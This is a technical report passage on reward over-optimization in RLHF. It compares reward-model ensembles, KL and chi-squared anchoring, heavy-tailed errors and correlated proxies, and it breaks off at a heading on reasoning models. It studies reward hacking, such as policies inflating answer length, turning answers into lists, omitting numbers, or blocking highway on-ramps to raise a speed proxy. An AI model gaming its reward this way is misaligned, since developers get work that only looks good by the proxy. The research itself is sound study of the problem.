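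The minimum is especially sensitive to constant offsets between the models' scores. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one model's scores changes none of its predictions. But that model's score would then almost never be the minimum, and the ensemble would in effect lose a member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

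### A small KL penalty with an ensemble

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model setup with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles of five reward models. All five learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to roughly match how often human annotators disagree.

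With best-of-$n$ sampling, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to any over-optimization, even with 12,500 samples, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Over-optimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimization required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

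The variance penalty may have worked by discouraging answers that one or two of the five models overrate, which a policy can move toward when it maximizes the mean. With noisy labels, the variance among the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% with the penalty.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

Coste and colleagues' five reward models all started from the same pretrained network (one already trained to predict text), so they may have shared many errors. To find out how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were to summarize Reddit posts, to be helpful in a dialogue, and to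 write summaries consistent with their source.

The 25 models performed about equally well on familiar data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones predicted people's preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4%, and the standard deviation between models was only 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 64 new summaries, two models made the same choice just 43% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26% if they had different pretraining.

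The optimizer's curse also affects reward models. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.21 points higher than an average one on the reward model used to pick it, 1.96 points higher on models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points higher on models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore share part of the overestimate, so an ensemble of them will underestimate its own error. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

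Eisenstein and colleagues then compared two kinds of five-member ensembles. In a pretraining ensemble, each member starts from a different pretrained network, while in a fine-tuning ensemble, all five start from the same one. With best-of-64 sampling and the mean rule, summaries chosen by the pretraining ensemble beat the original model's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

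The results of reinforcement learning on the dialogue task show how the ensembles interact with the KL penalty. A larger reward model provided the scores, and each column is a different KL weight $\beta$:

| Reward model used in training | $\beta$ = 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million, single | 0.64 | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 | – |
| 220 million, fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 | – |
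| 220 million, pretraining ensemble, mean | 0.68 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 | – |
| 220 million, pretraining ensemble, mean − standard deviation | 0.64 | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 | – |
| 3 billion, single | 0.76 | 1.59 | 2.02 | 2.32 | 2.25 |
| 3 billion, fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 0.76 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 2.48 | 2.56 |
| 3 billion, pretraining ensemble, mean | 0.76 | 1.72 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 2.65 |
| 3 billion, pretraining ensemble, mean − standard deviation | 0.73 | 1.70 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.69 |

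Under a strong KL penalty the policy hardly changes, so the choice of reward model makes little difference. The ensembles gain an advantage as the penalty weakens. When the reward models are small, though, even the pretraining ensemble yields less reward at $\beta=0.025$ than at $\beta=0.05$. The ensemble lets developers weaken the penalty further before the policy gets worse, but they can still weaken it too much.

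These scores may be too favorable, because the larger reward model learned from the same preference data and may have some of the same faults. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimization when they used a separate language model as the judge.

### Averaging or pessimism?

The results in the table also cast doubt on whether the uncertainty penalty helps. Subtracting the standard deviation barely changes the results with large reward models. With small ones at $\beta=0.025$, it halves the pretraining ensemble's reward. Most of the ensembles' benefit in these experiments came from averaging, which cancels errors but doesn't penalize uncertainty.

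*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) provides indirect evidence for the same conclusion. It proposes a single reward model built by merging several specialized copies of its layers, and compares it with ensembles of four reward models at a KL weight of 0.01. A language model judged the answers of the resulting policies. For the policy trained with the best merged model, the win rate exceeded the loss rate by 4 percentage points against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score, by 10 against the one trained with a variance penalty, and by 17 against the one trained on the minimum score. The mean therefore did best of the three ensemble methods against the merged model. Scoring answers with an ensemble of four took four times as long as with the merged model.

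In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, by contrast, only the mean led to over-optimization. One possible explanation is that subtracting the spread helps when each model makes large errors that the others don't share, and otherwise mostly discards good answers that the models score differently. But the results for the small dialogue models don't fit this explanation well, so it isn't clear in advance which rule will work best.

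### Flaws that every member shares

No combination rule helps if all the reward models are wrong in the same way. Suppose the five models in the earlier example all score a bad answer, C, between 2.9 and 3.1. C then beats A and B under every rule, and the low spread makes its high score look reliable.

Eisenstein and colleagues found five such flaws, and policies trained with an ensemble exploited them much as policies trained with a single reward model did:

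- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people hadn't preferred them.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the passages they shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- Summaries trained for consistency became very short and left out numbers. A summary that gives no figures can't get one wrong.

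Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy far from that data, where the reward models can all be wrong in the same way, as the value networks could be in the robot experiments.

### Why use both penalties

Eisenstein and colleagues call KL penalties and better reward models complementary. A KL penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward model, and it discourages changes that are clearly improvements. An ensemble raises the reward that a policy can reach at a given KL divergence. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit flaws that all members of the ensemble share.

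A further reason is that the preference data often come from a different model than the one being trained, so being close to the reference policy doesn't mean being close to the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, illustrate this with three possible answers that are equally likely under the reference policy. The data contain many comparisons involving a good answer but only one involving a bad answer. If the good answer is one point better, the person still has a 27% chance of picking the bad one.

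The policy can then shift toward the bad answer with little increase in KL divergence, because the reference policy already gives that answer a third of the probability. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that on some problems of this kind, direct preference optimization (DPO), which solves the anchored objective without a separate reward model, falls well short of the best available policy at least 9.9% of the time. This is true for every KL weight and any number of comparisons. An uncertainty penalty could prevent the mistake, since a single comparison is very weak evidence.

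*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, so using both penalties may not always be necessary. If the uncertainty penalty guards against the important errors, an anchor only limits how much the policy can improve, but it is hard to know beforehand whether the penalty does so.

### An ensemble that did worse than a single model

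Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive an uncertainty penalty from a single reward model. Their method, SignCert-PO, samples eight answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage $A$ is its score minus the average of the eight. Training makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative, so an error in the sign changes the policy in the wrong direction.

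The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features $h$ by a list of weights. If the weights are off by a vector of length at most $\epsilon$, the advantage is off by at most $\epsilon\,\|h-\bar h\|$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. SignCert-PO replaces $A$ with

$$\tilde A=A-\mathrm{sign}(A)\,\epsilon\,\|h-\bar h\|.$$

For answers that score above average, this is an uncertainty penalty that is larger when the answer's features are more unusual. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and a feature distance of 2, the penalty is 0.4, so an advantage of 1 shrinks to 0.6 and an advantage of 0.2 becomes −0.2. Training then makes the second answer less likely, even though it scored above average. Answers that score below average get a bonus of the same form.

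This penalty doesn't replace the anchor either. At a KL weight of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, training with SignCert-PO did better than the same training without it.

Ono and colleagues also tested ensembles of three reward models, using the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, in percent:

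| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble of three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 16 | 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 | 67 | 60 | 66 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25 | 64 | 38 | 72 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 91 |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38 | 27 | 38 | 49 |
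| Following instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 48 | 42 | 47 | 51 |

At the end of training, the ensemble did worse on summaries than a single reward model every time, and with Pythia 1B it did worse than no reinforcement learning. With a single reward model, Pythia 1B reached 56% partway through training and then fell to 21%, so stopping at the peak would have achieved most of what SignCert-PO did. Finding the peak requires the gold scores, which developers don't have in practice.

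### Why the ensemble results differ

The ensembles in the table had smaller members than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable. The smaller size can't explain the worst result, because an ensemble of three full-size models also scored only 6% with Pythia 1B. Ono and colleagues didn't report a test with full-size members for the other policies, so size may have affected those results.

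Three members may be too few, since Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three. But *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports less over-optimization with only three reward models, so ensemble size alone doesn't explain a result as bad as 6%.

The task accounts for some of the difference. Coste and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, the instruction-following benchmark in the last two rows of the table, and the ensemble beat the single reward model there too. The two papers' results are therefore closer than the 6% figure suggests, although in the newer tests the ensemble only returned the policy to about its starting level.

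The most likely explanation for the Pythia 1B result is that the reward models were poor and made similar errors. In the runs with a single reward model, that model agreed with the gold model on only 53% of pairs of the policy's own answers, barely above chance. The ensemble's members differed only in their random seeds, which is the less diverse kind of ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. One summary from the ensemble-trained policy repeats the word "help" about a dozen times. Reddit posts often ask for help, so all three reward models may have learned to favor such requests. Poor tuning could also have contributed, since Ono and colleagues list the settings they tried for the other methods but none for the ensemble's penalty weight.

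Better data helped far more than the ensemble did. With one reward model and about five times as many preference pairs, Pythia 1B's win rate rose from 21% to 63%. Retraining the reward model during the run, on answers from the current policy, raised it from 21% to 58%. New comparisons can correct an error that every reward model in the ensemble shares, which no rule for combining their scores can do.

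## Which distance to limit: why a small KL divergence can allow large errors

The damage that a KL penalty allows depends on how large the reward model's errors are, as well as on how far the policy moves. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain answer once in a million tries, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000 points but is accurate on everything else. Under the reference policy, the answer contributes only 0.01 to the average error. A new policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference, which raises the average error to 100. The KL divergence of the new policy is

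$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.08\text{ nats},$$

less than a hundredth of the smaller budget in the silent-teacher experiment. The total variation distance is small too, at 0.01. But the density ratio of the bad answer is 10,000, and the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

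is about 100. It equals the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it barely registers a rare answer that has become ten thousand times as likely.

### The chi-squared bound

Write $e(a)$ for the error of the estimated reward (estimate minus truth) and $\bar e$ for its average under the reference policy. The average error then changes by

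$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-1\right)\big(e(a)-\bar e\big).$$

Subtracting $\bar e$ makes no difference, because the first bracket averages zero under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. For the first bracket the root mean square is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and for the second it is the standard deviation of the error, $\sigma_e$. Therefore

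$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]\le\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

In the example, $\sigma_e$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ are both 10, so the bound is 100. The actual change is 99.99, just below the bound.

The KL divergence gives no such bound from the standard deviation alone. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation of 10, a policy with the same KL divergence of 0.08 nats could raise the average error by at most 4. The increase in error that a KL limit permits therefore depends on the whole shape of the error distribution, especially its extremes. Measuring $\sigma_e$ is also hard, because a sample of reference answers, like the earlier sample of human trades, would probably miss the rare bad answer.

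The optimal policies also differ. With a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}=1+\frac{\hat r(a)-\bar r}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average estimated reward under the reference policy. (If the formula would make some probabilities negative, those become zero and $\bar r$ shifts to compensate.) The density ratio thus grows linearly with the estimated reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Suppose every other answer in the example has an estimated reward of 0. With $\beta=1$, the chi-squared policy writes the bad answer 1% of the time, and with $\beta=0.5$ it does so 2% of the time. A KL penalty needs $\beta\approx1{,}085$ to keep the bad answer at 1%, and halving that weight raises it to 99%.

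### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some error distributions, no KL limit helps, however small. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

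The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of answers with a reward above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. Since each earns more than $t$, the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{p_t}$, where $p_t$ is the reference policy's chance of exceeding $t$. If the reward is heavy-tailed, $\ln(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

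For example, suppose the reward is pure error and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. With $c=10$:

| Threshold | Reference probability | New probability | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | $10^4$ |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 | $10^6$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | $10^8$ |

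Changing $\beta$ doesn't help either. The best attainable value of the anchored objective is $\beta\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. For a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite for every $\beta$.

A chi-squared limit rules out all three policies in the table, but its bound requires the error to have a finite variance. If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^{1.5}$, its variance is infinite. The same construction with a threshold of 100 million then raises the average error by 30 at a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01. A cap on the density ratio still limits the average error in that case, by the quantilizer's $1/q$ bound.

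The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary RLHF. It doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can hardly improve it, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error.

However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training has to find the extreme answers before it can make them more likely, and Kwa and colleagues expect that an ordinary KL penalty will more often let both the reward and the KL divergence grow. They consider the bad outcome more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust $\beta$ to hit a target. Under a cap, once the average reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it more effectively than improving ordinary answers does.

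Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading program trained on clipped rewards can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except Starling's scores on random tokens, which could have either a light or a heavy tail.

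Sampling reveals little about one-in-a-billion answers, so they also searched directly for token sequences that score highly under Starling. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that writes it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gains only about 0.02 in average reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead sample only from the best 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary answers. The KL penalty therefore discourages this exploit very effectively.

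The evidence suggests light tails, though a stronger search might find worse exploits, and two models are weak evidence about reward models in general. Strictly speaking, no reward over texts of limited length can be heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many such texts. The practical question is whether errors grow faster than the answers become improbable.

Light tails aren't enough for safety, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward is unbounded and the error is both light-tailed *and independent of the true reward*. Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell, probably because the errors depended on the true reward.

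A counterexample in the same paper shows how that can happen. The true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the true reward, except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy also includes normal noise with variance 4. The noise averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet almost all answers with extremely high proxy scores come from this noisy range, so selecting them can't raise the true reward above 1.

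### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a chi-squared penalty into DPO by changing one function in its loss. For each comparison, let $z_+$ be the density ratio of the preferred answer and $z_-$ that of the rejected one. DPO minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\phi(z_+)-\beta\phi(z_-)\big),\qquad \phi(z)=\ln z,$$

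where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The logarithm comes from solving the KL-anchored optimum for the reward. Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, uses

$$\phi(z)=z+\ln z$$

instead and clips the difference between the two terms to the range that the true rewards allow. The new function comes from the same calculation with the penalty $\frac12\chi^2+\mathrm{KL}$. A pure chi-squared penalty can give an answer zero probability, and then the policy no longer determines that answer's reward. The KL part keeps every probability positive, and any positive weight on it is enough for the theory.

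Suppose the data imply that one answer is better by $10\beta$ than another whose density ratio is 1. DPO raises the better answer's density ratio to about 22,000, and χPO raises it to 8.8.

### Why this anchor works as pessimism

The guarantee for χPO rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above. Let $\epsilon$ be the root mean square error of the estimated reward under the reference policy, and let $C(\pi)=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The estimated value of any policy $\pi$ is then off by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes its estimated value minus $\beta C(\pi)$, its regret against any other policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

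$$\text{regret}\le\epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}+\beta C(\pi^*)+\Big[\epsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}-\beta C(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket is the possible overestimate of the chosen policy minus its penalty. A square root grows more slowly than a straight line, so the bracket is at most $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$ for any policy the program chooses. With $\beta=\epsilon/(2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)})$, the total is $2\epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$.

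Like the guarantee that Jin and colleagues obtained by subtracting an uncertainty penalty, this one needs data on only one good policy. Buckman and colleagues derived anchoring by assuming maximal uncertainty everywhere, but $\epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ is an informative estimate of uncertainty because the comparisons come from the reference policy. With $n$ samples, an answer $a$ is tried $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ times on average, so a low reference probability also means little data. The error $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, and $\beta$ can shrink with it, which avoids the threshold that stopped the anchored gridworld policies short of the optimum.

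The full theorem of Huang and colleagues has larger constants. Because their algorithm learns from preferences, the bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true rewards. For $R=5$ that is about 22,000. They note that earlier results for the Bradley–Terry formula share this factor. The best $\beta$ also depends on how well the data cover the unknown comparison policy. And if people's preferences don't come from a single reward, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover one policy.

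Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, find the same contrast when the goal is to maximize the anchored objective itself. Both penalties need a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to come within $\epsilon$ of its maximum. Under KL, the number must also grow with the best policy's density ratio, and their algorithm also subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Under chi-squared, their algorithm needs no uncertainty penalty, and the number of samples doesn't depend on that ratio.

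A small KL divergence can allow large errors because the function it averages curves very little at large density ratios. Under the reference policy, KL averages $z\ln z$, where $z$ is the density ratio, and chi-squared averages $(z-1)^2$. The second derivative is $1/z$ for KL, which approaches zero as $z$ grows, and a constant 2 for chi-squared. The anchored objective also counts closeness to the reference as part of the score, so maximizing it doesn't guarantee a high true reward.

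### An example and a summarization test

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 1/2, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$. One rare answer is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all the remaining answers. A dataset of $n$ comparisons often includes neither rare answer, so the fitted reward model may have their values swapped.

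With $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the KL-anchored policy gives the worthless rare answer 69% of the time, and the χPO policy gives it 0.05% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 lowers the KL-anchored policy's rate to 1.5%, so a better weight would mostly prevent this error. In a more elaborate version of the problem, no KL weight works well.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

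| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is far less sensitive to a bad setting. At the best setting of each method, however, the difference is 0.7 points, within the margin of error. Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ also favors χPO somewhat, since its penalty contains the KL penalty and adds to it. Developers who can test several settings might gain little from switching, but those who can't measure true quality would have much more reason to.

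### Correlated proxies

Designers often pick a proxy reward because it tracks what they want under normal behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

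In the traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true goal is short commutes, and the reference policy is ordinary human driving. On normal roads, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so cars already on the highway went faster while the others waited indefinitely.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. If a policy raises the proxy by $g$, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it raises the true reward by at least

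$$\frac1\rho\left(g-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proxy equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus an unrelated part with variance $1-\rho^2$. Applying the chi-squared bound to that part gives the square root. With $\rho=0.8$, $\chi^2=1$ and $g=0.9$, the true reward rises by at least 0.375.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from pessimism instead. They look for the policy with the best worst case over every reward whose correlation with the proxy is $\rho$. The worst case turns out to be exactly

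$$\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2},$$

which is 0.46 in the same example. The $g^2$ appears because some movement away from the reference is needed to raise the proxy at all, and only the rest gives the adversary an opening. Choosing the policy with the best worst case therefore amounts to anchoring with a chi-squared penalty, without any estimate of uncertainty for individual actions.

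In tasks with many steps, both papers compare how often the two policies visit each state and action, since small changes in behavior can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses eventually led to very different glucose levels. For a chatbot that writes one answer, this comparison is the same as comparing how likely the two policies are to give each answer.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table shows the true reward (higher is better), as the median of five runs at the best weight for each penalty:

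| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes (gridworld) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

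All of the penalties prevent the collapse. For insulin, comparing visits instead of actions matters much more than the choice of divergence. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on visited states alone reached −10.24, better than any chi-squared penalty. The chatbot's gain of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between KL runs, and its "true" reward is a larger reward model. These results support limiting visits more strongly than they support replacing KL. They also depend on using the true reward to choose each penalty's weight.

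Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than that method achieved in the same environments, and better than an ensemble of reward models achieved in the chatbot task. Their method optimizes the worst case directly, so this measure favors it. They know of no principled way to choose $\rho$, and they selected values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

A separate network estimates the density ratio of visits. They also found that when this network had too little training, the policy still went to places the reference policy never visits. Training the network longer reduced this.

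Text poses another difficulty because density ratios multiply across tokens. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 190 million, while the KL divergence is only 19 nats. Such large ratios make a chi-squared penalty on long answers hard to estimate from samples, which is one practical reason KL is popular.

### One weight for both penalties

Chi-squared anchoring can do the work of an uncertainty penalty. Hahami and colleagues go the other way and derive an uncertainty penalty from a KL divergence. Their reward model outputs a probability distribution $p$ over an answer's reward, which could be the spread of an ensemble's scores. An adversary may replace $p$ with a more pessimistic distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ per nat. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

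$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big(\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big)=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the anchored objective from the start of the report with the sign of the reward reversed, so it has the same kind of solution, with $Q$ proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. The anchor now keeps the adversary's beliefs near $p$ instead of a policy near a reference.

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, completing the square in the exponent gives

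$$\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ as the weight of the policy's KL penalty. Lowering it then loosens the anchor and strengthens the uncertainty penalty at the same time. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often. Answer A has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and answer B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy then chooses B this often:

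| $\beta$ | Using the mean reward | Using the effective reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | almost never |

As the anchor weakens, a policy that uses the mean reward shifts all its probability to the uncertain answer, while one that uses the effective reward makes that answer less likely.

The ensemble rules from the reward-model experiments are special cases. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary can't afford to move and the formula gives the mean score. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. The normal case is the mean minus $\kappa$ times the variance, with $\kappa=1/(2\beta)$. For the five scores 1.0, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 6.0 from the earlier example:

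| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2$\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −13.6 |

At $\beta=1$ the variance rule already gives a value below the lowest of the five scores, which no weighted average of those scores could do. The unusually high score of 6 makes the variance, and therefore the penalty, large, whereas the exact formula gives most weight to low scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. But with five members, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

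Hahami and colleagues use one $\beta$ for both purposes for convenience, and they say that the two weights need not be equal. At the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the shared value would imply $\kappa=50$, and the exact formula would be nearly identical to the minimum. The pessimism is also an assumption, made by including an adversary because the designer fears errors that the policy will exploit. A Bayesian derivation in the Hahami paper instead gives $+\beta\ln\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which *raises* the reward of uncertain answers. The paper illustrates the pessimistic formula with a ten-member ensemble but trains no policies with it, so its practical value is untested.

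Experiments with a different worst-case rule give some reason for caution about small values of $\beta$. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained one policy to maximize worst-case reward and another to minimize worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the same plausible reward. Suppose one answer is certain to be worth 0.5 and another is worth somewhere between 0.4 and 3. Maximizing worst-case reward selects the certain answer, while minimizing worst-case regret selects the other, because choosing the certain answer could forgo 2.5 points and choosing the other risks only 0.1.

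In tests by Wang and colleagues, the policy trained on worst-case reward peaked at a gold score of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.43 for the policy trained on worst-case regret. The regret-based method uses no KL penalty and hedges by keeping some probability on several highly rated answers.

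## Reasoning models trained with little or no KL penalty

Several developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty that anchors a policy to a trusted model. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and they learn largely from rewards that a program can check. With an exact check there is no reward model to over-optimize, so the penalty seems unnecessary, but only if the checker has no loopholes. When there is a loophole, a KL penalty has often kept the policy from exploiting it, though in one small experiment the penalty preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed.

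### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against unit tests. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and −1 for an incorrect one. It rewrites the problems to have whole-number answers, which are easy to compare. For example, if the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt b)/c$, the new question asks for $a+b+c$. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and leaves out proofs and other problems that a simple rule can't grade.

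DAPO builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO. Like SignCert-PO, it compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. It also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are correct under DAPO's rewards, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The original GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty.

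### Why developers dropped the penalty

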